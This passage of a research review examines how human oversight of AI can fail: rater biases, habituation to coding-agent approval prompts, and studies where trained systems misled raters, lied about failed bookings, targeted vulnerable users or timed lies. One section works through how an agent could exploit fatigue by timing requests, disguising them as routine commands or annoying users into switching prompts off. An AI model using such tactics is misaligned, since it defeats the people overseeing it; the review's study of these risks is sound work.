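Citations are a clearer case of a shortcut. Miroyan and colleagues found that users favoured answers with more citations. They used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so users apparently gave an answer almost as much credit for citations that had nothing to do with the claim. The researchers stress that these are correlations, and users may have liked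 answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a similar pattern in votes on literature reviews, where many visible citation markers seemed to make an answer look more scholarly.

Researchers judging answers about scientific literature seem less swayed by how an answer looks. *SciArena* reports that its voters preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. In Hou and colleagues' reanalysis of those votes, having more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points per standard deviation, while citing a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8 points. The voters had both access to the cited sources and the training to recognise a misplaced reference, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

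A citation suggests that a claim is well supported as long as someone might check the source. If raters reward citations without opening the links, training doesn't favor sources that support the claim over ones that don't.

### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving language models hidden instructions, such as to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to be cautious and uncertain. Paid raters then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves, about 60 for each style of instruction.

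| Style of answer | Raters marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most factual errors, but raters marked the fewest in them. If every error they marked was real, raters caught fewer than one in ten of the errors in assertive answers and more than half of those in cautious ones. The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers checked so few answers, and the researchers also knew what they were testing. The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tone.

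Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the missed errors. To test the raters' attention, the researchers sometimes included answers that the model had written to different questions. The raters gave these answers the lower score more than 97 percent of the time. But they also marked them as less factually accurate, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. They seem to have let an overall impression affect their other judgements. Their instructions were to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, which takes far more effort than forming an impression.

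Relying on tone is a shortcut that is sometimes reasonable, because people who know a subject often speak about it with more confidence. In this experiment, however, the confident tone came from an instruction, so it was not evidence of the model's knowledge. Tone is also closer to persuasion than length or order is, because it affects ratings by changing what the rater believes.

Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, so a model trained on such ratings might learn to sound more certain. Hosking and colleagues found some preliminary evidence for this. Answers from Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models' answers of the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and experiments that train models to convince raters are a more direct test. The study also used models from 2023. Newer models make fewer simple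 mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to find, which would make raters rely more on tone.

### AI judges have different biases

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. Many of the figures on rating bias now come from studies of these AI judges, but those figures are a poor guide to bias in people.

The order of answers strongly affects AI judges, but not always in the same direction. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of such judges in several languages, showed them each pair of answers in both orders. The judges chose whichever answer came first in 15.0 percent of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2 percent, so position decided nearly one comparison in five. But in Wedgwood and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer more than 60 percent of the time.

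Many AI judges also favour length more than people do. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges preferred the longer of two summaries about 74 percent of the time, and the winning summary was 13 or 14 words longer on average. Two of the four judges that Hou and colleagues tested strongly favoured longer answers on the same SciArena pairs where the researchers had shown no clear preference. Telling the judges to ignore length changed at most 3 percent of their decisions.

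AI judges and people differ most on formatting. Across the same 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time, while four of five AI judges chose it almost every time. A model trained on those judges' verdicts would learn to add headings and bullet points to almost everything it writes.

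## Approval by habit

A developer who has just approved forty harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain this kind of habituation as an effect of memory. When people first see something, the brain forms a model of it, then automatically and unconsciously compares later sights with that model. If they match, people rely on the model and pay less attention to what is in front of them.

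If this is right, attention should recover when the memory fades during a break or when the thing looks different. People may also ignore something new because it resembles something familiar.

### Security warnings

Brain scans show that the decline starts early. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports scans of 22 people who saw security warnings and ordinary software screens six times each. With repetition, activity fell steadily in visual areas and rose in regions linked to mind wandering. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens, but the response to both fell at about the same rate. A weaker response doesn't prove that people missed anything, though, because the brain also processes familiar images more efficiently.

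Vance and colleagues also measured behaviour. They told students to install three apps a day from an online store on their own phones, every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and the students had passed a quiz on the list. The students saw about five permission warnings a day, and roughly a third contained a forbidden request.

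At the start, students rejected 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55 percent. The other 47, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, still rejected 76 percent.

The fitted model shows how gradually the habit builds. For a warning that never changes, and leaving out the effect of breaks, the chance of rejecting a risky app after n earlier warnings is about

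sigmoid(2.08 − 0.027n).

This gives an 89 percent chance of rejection for the first warning and 54 percent after 71, the average number that a student saw. Each warning lowers the odds of a rejection by less than 3 percent, a change nobody would notice from one day to the next. The odds were about twice as high when a student had gone a day or more without a warning.

The students may also have grown bored or learned that nothing bad happened when they disobeyed. But both groups had the same reasons to be bored, so the 21-point difference between them is good evidence that the unchanging look was part of the cause.

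#### Warnings that look like something else

Habituation to a harmless message can carry over to a warning people have never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings*, paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman in a web browser. After each picture, a box showed their score and they had to click "continue". A different message replaced the score box either after the first picture or after 14 score boxes. The table shows the odds from the researchers' statistical model as percentages.

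| Message | Resemblance to the score box | Clicked through when shown first | Clicked through after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program | Low | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | Low | 13% | 8% |

The rise for the add-on message was statistically borderline, and the fall for the spreadsheet could be chance. To check whether tiredness explained the results, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck. People dismissed it no faster after 14 score boxes than after none. But the messages also differed in content, and people may stay wary of saving an unknown program whatever the message looks like.

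A later paper with the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments, two of them in the field. It concludes that habituation to routine notifications can carry over to warnings even when people can consciously tell the two apart, but that this happens less when warnings look different or require a different kind of response. Approval prompts for coding agents tend not to differ in either way. The prompt for a command that runs tests usually has the same layout and keys as the prompt for a command that deletes a database.

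#### Warnings that people heed

Habituation doesn't make every warning useless. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million browser warnings. People continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but past 70.2 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 people why they had heeded or ignored a warning they had just seen. Their reasons varied with the situation, and neither habituation nor any other single failure dominated.

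The browser records show that many people do stop, and they record behaviour directly, whereas a survey may miss an unconscious process because people can't easily report it. Frequency may explain part of the difference, since most people rarely see a malware warning, while a developer can see dozens of approval prompts in a day. But frequency alone may not be enough, since more frequent cookie banners did not measurably change people's choices in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues.

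### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and Amazon has reported almost the same figure for its coding agent, Kiro. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro*, examined a week of Kiro sessions. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8 percent of its actions, and users approved 97.1 percent of the requests, so they refused about one in 220 of all its actions.

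These rates leave out people who have stopped answering prompts. Users had switched approvals off from the start in 13.4 percent of the Kiro sessions. Anthropic reports a figure of 25 percent for interactive Claude Code sessions, and that 62 percent of users have at some time switched prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. People who still answer prompts may be more careful than average.

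A high approval rate has an innocent explanation, which is that nearly all the requests are fine. Let b be the share of requests that a careful user would refuse, c the chance that a real user catches one of these, and f the share of good requests that the user refuses anyway. The refusal rate is

bc + (1 − b)f.

If one request in 1,000 deserves a refusal, a careful user who makes no mistakes approves 99.9 percent of requests, and a user who reads nothing approves 100 percent. In practice, nobody could tell the two apart by their approval rates. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show whether users approve requests out of habit either, since a plan offers more to object to.

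Most requests are probably safe. When Amazon's staff tried an automated reviewer for Kiro, it blocked fewer than 1 percent of the actions it examined. To find out whether people are paying attention, someone has to plant a request they ought to refuse.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew that they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about approvals.

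Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. With this many testers, chance alone could move the figure by about 2 percentage points either way. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer caught far more of the same commands.

The 5 percent refusal rate is only slightly above the 3 percent of all prompts that users refuse in ordinary work. The two figures come from different groups of people, but the comparison suggests that late in a session, the danger of the command had little effect on whether people approved it.

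The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because the files were not their own and they could reasonably conclude that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the study measures how people respond to a danger they have no reason to expect. Testers might do much better after catching one. Whether a command is clearly dangerous is also partly a matter of opinion. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

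The fall from 17 to 5 percent is the most relevant result for habituation, but also the least secure. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been people who worked fast and read little from the beginning. The direction agrees with the app-store experiment, so habituation is a likely cause, but the size of the effect could be quite different from 12 points. Anthropic also published the study in an announcement that it was replacing manual approval as the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

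Some evidence suggests that people approve harmful actions in real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. An AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the figure is a poor estimate of how common such approvals are overall.

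#### A game of approvals

People are better at spotting threats when they expect danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Over about 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three.

The game is weaker evidence than the study with testers, because anyone could play and nothing was at stake. Players also knew that the game was about spotting threats, and about 34 percent of the commands they saw were threats. That probably explains much of the difference between players, who caught two-thirds of the threats, and Anthropic's testers, who caught fewer than one in seven, although the two groups also saw different commands. Players missed a larger share of threats towards the end of a run, but they may have been rushing because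 time was running out.

### Why people don't read

Many developers admit to approving coding agents' requests without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action. The share who said they often approved requests this way ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type.

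Being careful in general doesn't seem to reduce habitual approval much. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70 percent) than those who didn't (43 percent). That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more by habit.

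The sample was not representative, and people reported their own behaviour, which they may well have underestimated. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

Some people approve blindly because reading wouldn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but its effect depends on what is in the script, which a developer can't learn by studying the prompt.

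Reading every prompt also takes time and seldom reveals a danger. If a developer spends five seconds on each prompt and one in 1,000 is dangerous, she reads for about 83 minutes to find each one. So the innocent explanation of the 97 percent and the worrying one are probably both true. Nearly all requests are safe, so people stop checking them. This habit does little harm as long as dangerous requests stay rare and arrive at random, but an agent partly controls when and how they arrive.

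### Watching an agent work

Some overseers watch an agent's actions instead of answering a prompt for each one. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with 22 people and 16 imitation websites, each containing one dark pattern. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised eight more tasks by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that clicks and types on websites. They could pause the video, and skipping the rest counted as stopping the agent.

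Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern an average of 72 percent of the time when working alone and 85 percent when supervising. Tang and colleagues' results show that supervision helped in 10 tasks, made no difference in four and hurt in two, although they write that it helped in 14. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the results for single tasks are unreliable.

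Much of the improvement may be due to the agent. Two of the largest gains came on pre-ticked boxes and trick questions, where Operator stopped to ask for confirmation even when unsupervised. People also stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, which let them avoid some dark patterns without noticing them.

People supervising an agent reported seeing no dark pattern in 66 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked or the tab it had opened. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." The dark patterns in this study came from the websites, but the same narrow attention would also make an agent's own bad choices harder to notice, because supervisors look where the agent goes.

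When the recording showed Operator asking for confirmation, people almost always examined the action before agreeing. Sessions lasted about an hour and contained few such requests, so people had little time to get used to them.

### What an agent could gain

The figures from Anthropic's study give a rough idea of what an agent could gain by timing its requests. If the share of dangerous commands caught falls from 17 to 5 percent over a session, the share approved rises from 83 to 95 percent. That 12-point gain is about three times what the best button order achieved in the cookie experiment. By the standard sample-size rule, about 160 requests at each position in the session would be enough to detect it.

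An agent probably wouldn't benefit from sending 50 pointless requests to tire the overseer. At the usual refusal rate of 3 percent, users would refuse one or two of them, and all of them would delay the work. Postponing a doubtful request until later in the session has much smaller drawbacks, since many sessions contain dozens of prompts anyway. But people approve 83 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, so an agent has little need to wait.

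An AI system may gain more from how it words its requests. If habituation carries over between things that look alike, a doubtful request is most likely to be approved when it resembles the routine ones. In Wauters's game, players missed 52.5 percent of the threats hidden behind a familiar kind of command, such as `npm run analyze`, and 28.4 percent of other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. The game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt, so the players could have checked. A coding agent can have good reasons to put commands into a script, but the resulting prompt is shorter and more familiar whatever the reason.

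An agent would gain the most by annoying people until they switch the approval prompts off. Approvals had been automatic in 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files, and some users had chosen this because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. An agent that asks too often could therefore end up with no oversight. But training could not easily reward this, because the benefit comes in later sessions, and a procedure that scores each session separately would not connect it with the earlier requests.

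The other effects are easier to learn within a session, but only if the overseer gets tired during training. Much training happens in simulated environments where nobody answers the agent's requests, or where a program approves them by a fixed rule, so the agent can't learn there that people read less after the fiftieth request. Training on live users, as Cursor does, would provide that information.

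No one has reported an AI system that learned to exploit habituation in this way. In Anthropic's study the experimenters planted the dangerous command, and Wauters wrote the threats in his game. Anthropic also describes incidents from its own use of Claude Code, such as an agent deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction. Those agents went too far in trying to finish a task, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that they timed or worded their requests to avoid scrutiny.

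Few people may have tested whether agents exploit habitual approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident, easier to skim or longer as its user shows signs of fatigue. A correlation would not prove that the agent is responding to the fatigue, because users tire late in a session, when the agent's work has also changed. A better test would run the same agent twice from the same point in the same task, once with a record of a user who reads every prompt and once with a record of a user who approves everything within a second, and compare what it asks for next.

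## Experiments in which a learning system exploited people's weaknesses

Several learning systems have raised their scores by exploiting a human weakness, although none did it by wearing down people who answer approval prompts. The weakness can be in perception, movement, learning (how people adjust their choices to rewards) or belief (what they can be led to think). Some experiments used language models in place of people, so they can show what training does when feedback is exploitable, but not whether real people give such feedback.

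### A hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots without writing down a goal for them. A person watched two short clips of a robot and picked the one that looked closer to the goal, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time.

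Another robot was supposed to grasp objects. It moved its hand between the camera and the object instead, so that on the screen it seemed to be holding it. The robot had no control over the camera or the rating screen. It could only move its hand, but that was enough, because a camera image is flat. A point that is X metres to the side of the camera's line of sight and Z metres away appears in the picture at

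x = fX/Z,

where f depends on the lens. A hand 10 centimetres to the side at a distance of 1 metre therefore appears in the same place as a ball 20 centimetres to the side at 2 metres.

This is the clearest case of a learning system exploiting human perception. Nobody designed the trick, and the raters were real people trying to judge the robot's work. Part of the problem was that a single camera gives little evidence of depth. But people can often judge depth in a flat picture if it contains the right cues, and the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines as cues. OpenAI describes the case in a few sentences and doesn't report how many raters the robot fooled or how often.

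### Steering choices with a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, searched for human weaknesses on purpose and tested what they found on real people in three tasks. Training a system directly on people would have taken too long, so they worked in two steps. They first trained a small neural network, the "learner model", to predict what people do in a task. The network keeps a running summary of what a person has done and seen, and training minimised

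−Σ log P(the choice the person actually made),

summed over all the choices of all the participants. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to steer it. Only after that did the adversary play against people.

#### Two squares with equal payouts

In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether one square, both or neither would pay out. It earned reward whenever the participant picked the square the researchers had chosen as the target. The adversary couldn't always pay out on the target, because it had to assign exactly 25 payouts to each square over the whole game.

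The researchers trained the learner model on the earlier choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 people recruited online. On average, these participants picked the target 70 percent of the time, although both squares had the same number of payouts.

The trick works because participants see the result only for the square they pick, so they never find out when the other square would have paid out. In simulations, the adversary first paid out on the target several times in a row. Once the learner model was likely to keep picking the target, the adversary used up the other square's payouts while they would go unseen. It then paid out on the target only some of the time, which hardly weakened the model's preference and saved payouts for later. If the model picked the other square, the adversary paid out on the target more often for a while.

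One simulated player tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a payout on the other square just after each of these visits.

The participants' choices were reasonable, because as far as they could see, the target produced rewards more often. They were vulnerable because they learned from a biased sample and were predictable enough for the adversary to choose that sample. An overseer is in a similar position if she never learns what would have happened had she refused a request.

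The adversary needed a good model of people to do this. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it steered that algorithm to the target 73 percent of the time. Its success rate fell to 58 percent against the learner model of human choices, compared with 76 percent for the adversary trained on human choices.

#### Holding back a key press

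The second task tested a motor weakness. Participants saw a shape on each of 350 rounds. On 90% of rounds the shape meant they should press the space bar, and on the rest it meant they should not. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes. It received no information about how each participant was responding, so it had to find an order that caused mistakes in people generally.

With the adversary's order, 139 people made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the hold-back shapes towards the end of the task, when people were more likely to press by mistake. But it kept them spread out, probably because clustering them would have made people more careful.

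Two extra mistakes in 350 rounds is a small effect, but only 35 of those rounds called for holding back. If all the extra mistakes happened there, the failure rate on those rounds rose by about 6 percentage points. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more mistakes, so the result applies to fairly attentive people. They collected the adversarial data after the random data, so differences between the two groups of participants may explain part of the gap.

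An agent with some control over when its questionable requests arrive would have roughly the same control that this adversary had. The comparison fits developers who answer prompts by reflex much better than those who stop to read them.

#### A partner who repays at first

In the third task, participants played ten rounds as an investor. In each round they received 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and could give any number of them to a partner. The researchers tripled the gift. The partner, played by the adversary, then returned none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the tripled amount. The researchers had trained the learner model on the choices of 232 people whose partner acted at random.

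The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as it could. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that acted at random. It repaid a lot in the early rounds, even to people who had invested little, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. This strategy exploited the belief investors had formed that a partner who had repaid them would keep doing so.

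The researchers rewarded a second adversary for making the two players' totals equal. In games against 155 people, it left a smaller gap between the players than random repayments did. Whether the method produced an exploitative or a fair partner therefore depended on the reward.

#### An audit for steering

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the squares and key-press tasks to find out how the adversary changes people's behaviour. They fitted a much smaller network, with four internal variables, and calculated its fixed points, which are the preferences the model settles on if the same thing keeps happening, such as an option repeatedly giving no reward.

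In the squares task, this no-reward fixed point moved from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 against the adversary. If these numbers are log-odds, as the paper's units suggest, people chose the option 44 percent of the time at the first value and 75 percent at the second. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes how people respond to rewards in general, rather than pushing them one choice at a time.

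They propose an audit based on this result. An auditor would fit the small network to each user's record of choices and rewards, calculate that user's no-reward fixed point, and raise an alarm if it drifted outside the range found in people nobody was steering. For AI oversight, the record could be an overseer's approvals and their outcomes. But an overseer's habits can also change for good reasons. If an agent becomes more reliable, people should approve more of its requests, and the auditor would need other evidence to distinguish this from steering.

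In the reanalysis, a person's fixed point before any steering also predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. An auditor could use this to identify vulnerable people in advance, but the prediction may be weaker than it looks. If susceptibility is measured by how far the fixed point moved, people who start low may seem more susceptible only because they have further to rise. The reported slope is −0.86, and it would be −1 if people's starting points were unrelated to where they ended up.

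### Answers that convince raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each story answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program, and paid them more for correct judgements.

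The researchers used three rewards in training. For the story questions, one reward model predicted human judgements of similar arguments, and another predicted votes on the public platform Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward after a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

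| Task and reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. On the story questions, with the first reward model, raters misjudged 58.5 percent of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

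The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more believable evidence, so the weakness on the story questions was belief-related. The programs are a more mixed case. Some wrong programs passed every test a rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test.

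The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on their own tests. This resembles obstruction, because it makes programs laborious to check without involving any false statement. But the training reward did not depend on readability, so the messy code may have been a side effect.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code behind the study and found serious problems. In the story task, the reward models saw the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story, which wasn't enough to determine the answer in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. In the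 programming task, the software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited each program to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged dense code.

Wen's team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because human judges often lack the full text too. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent in training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the model still didn't trade accuracy for reward. So the cut stories alone don't explain the original result, which seems to depend on details of the set-up.

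The critics did not repeat the study with human raters or overturn its main finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these trained models. But the study is much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect, because a developer who gives both models the information they need makes honesty a better way to earn reward.

### Learning whom to fool

A model can also learn to treat different people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Another copy of the original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, simulated most of them.

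In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

In a therapy-like setting, the researchers included some users who gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. With so few of these users, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

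A small calculation shows why 2 percent can be enough. Suppose a trick raises approval by 40 points among 2 percent of users and lowers it by 5 points among the rest. For a model that treats everyone alike, the trick changes average approval by

0.02 × 40 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.1 points,

so training removes it. A model that can tell the two groups apart gains 40 points with the first and loses nothing with the second. It learns this more slowly, because the first group supplies few of the training examples, but the reward still favours the trick.

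Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about which paid rater will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on average across raters. But if a coding agent works with one developer for hours and can measure how quickly she answers its prompts, it has a clue to how carefully she reads them.

The researchers tried to remove the behaviour by having another model veto harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying, but the model then more often discouraged users from booking. The veto model was less likely to veto this, and users would probably find it harder to notice. Mixing in safety training data did little, even when it made up 75 percent of the total.

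The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the study can't show how many real people are easy to exploit. It does show that feedback that is good on average offers little protection if the model can recognise the users whose feedback is poor.

### When to lie

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) trained an AI assistant to choose when to lie, since one that lies all the time soon loses its influence. They tested it on 75 university students, who played 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided influence points among the three students and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points given to whoever had answered correctly.

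For the first ten rounds the assistant answered correctly 75 percent of the time. After that, it decided in each round whether to lie, aiming to do as much damage as possible over the rest of the game. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of the student who had been most accurate so far.

To plan its lies, the assistant needed to predict how they would affect the team's trust. The researchers tried two models of trust. One, adapted from earlier research on trust in robots, starts from an average trust of

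(1 + w_s n_s) / (2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f),

where n_s and n_f count the assistant's right and wrong answers, and w_s and w_f set how much each kind matters. If both weights are 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has a trust of 75 percent, and one more wrong answer lowers it to 69 percent. An assistant with only two right answers and none wrong also has 75 percent but falls to 60 percent after a mistake. By this formula, a long record makes each lie cheaper.

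The other model, a neural network fitted to data from the game, predicted the students' behaviour better. The 13 teams whose assistant used this network scored significantly lower after the lies began. The 12 teams with the other version also scored lower, but that drop could be due to chance. Teams gave the network-guided assistant's answers fewer and fewer points as the game went on, but Musaffar and colleagues argue that this distrust came too late to prevent the harm.

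No team played the last 15 rounds with an honest assistant or with one that lied at random, so the study can't separate the effect of well-timed lies from that of more wrong answers. The assistant also had unusually good information, because everyone learned the correct answer after each round. Language models that divided the points using the same game records also did worse under attack, so an AI reviewer would not necessarily be safer than a human one.

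### Pitches for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over customers, voters and social media users. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience with 20 different personalities. For each product, candidate or news story, the model being trained wrote two messages, and training reinforced the one that most of the audience preferred. In the version shown here, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for false claims.

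| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% of messages | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, comes from the third row. Even after that increase, fewer than one message in twenty contained disinformation. In the last row, disinformation fell.

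El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. Training against simulated customers therefore made the pitches more persuasive to people too. False claims can't explain most of that gain, because only 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches contained any. Even if people had preferred every one of those pitches instead of half of them, that would account for only 1.3 of the 6.2 points above 50 percent. The rest came from something else in the wording, possibly clearer writing, more enthusiasm or a presentation trick.

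### Training on real users

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained a model called AdLlama to write better advertisements by learning from people's clicks. Researchers trained a reward model on past results, used it to train AdLlama, and ran an A/B test. AdLlama is the closest advertising equivalent of a system trained on an overseer's clicks, but it is not a clear case of exploitation, because a plain description of a useful product also gets more clicks.

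Meta's chatbot, which collected heart reactions by saying goodbye, is a clearer case. It relied on a habit of its users, so the weakness is closest to learning-related. Han and colleagues also found that their predictor of hearts sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being turned down. The chatbot's helpfulness scores fell as the researchers gave hearts more weight in training.

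The GPT-4o update of April 2025 affected far more people. OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to its later account, the company tried the update before launch on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' response.

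Users' preference for agreement therefore helped shape the model in training and then helped it pass the test that should have caught the problem. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so it isn't clear how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

### What kinds of weakness the systems found

| Case | People involved | Weakness used | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Real raters | Judging depth in a flat picture | Perceptual |
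| Two squares | Real participants | Learning only from the payouts they saw | Learning-related |
| Holding back a key press | Real participants | Difficulty stopping a practised response | Motor |
| Investing with a partner | Real participants | Expecting early generosity to continue | Belief-related |
| Story answers and programs | Real raters, after training on a substitute for them | Believing consistent arguments; too few tests | Belief-related |
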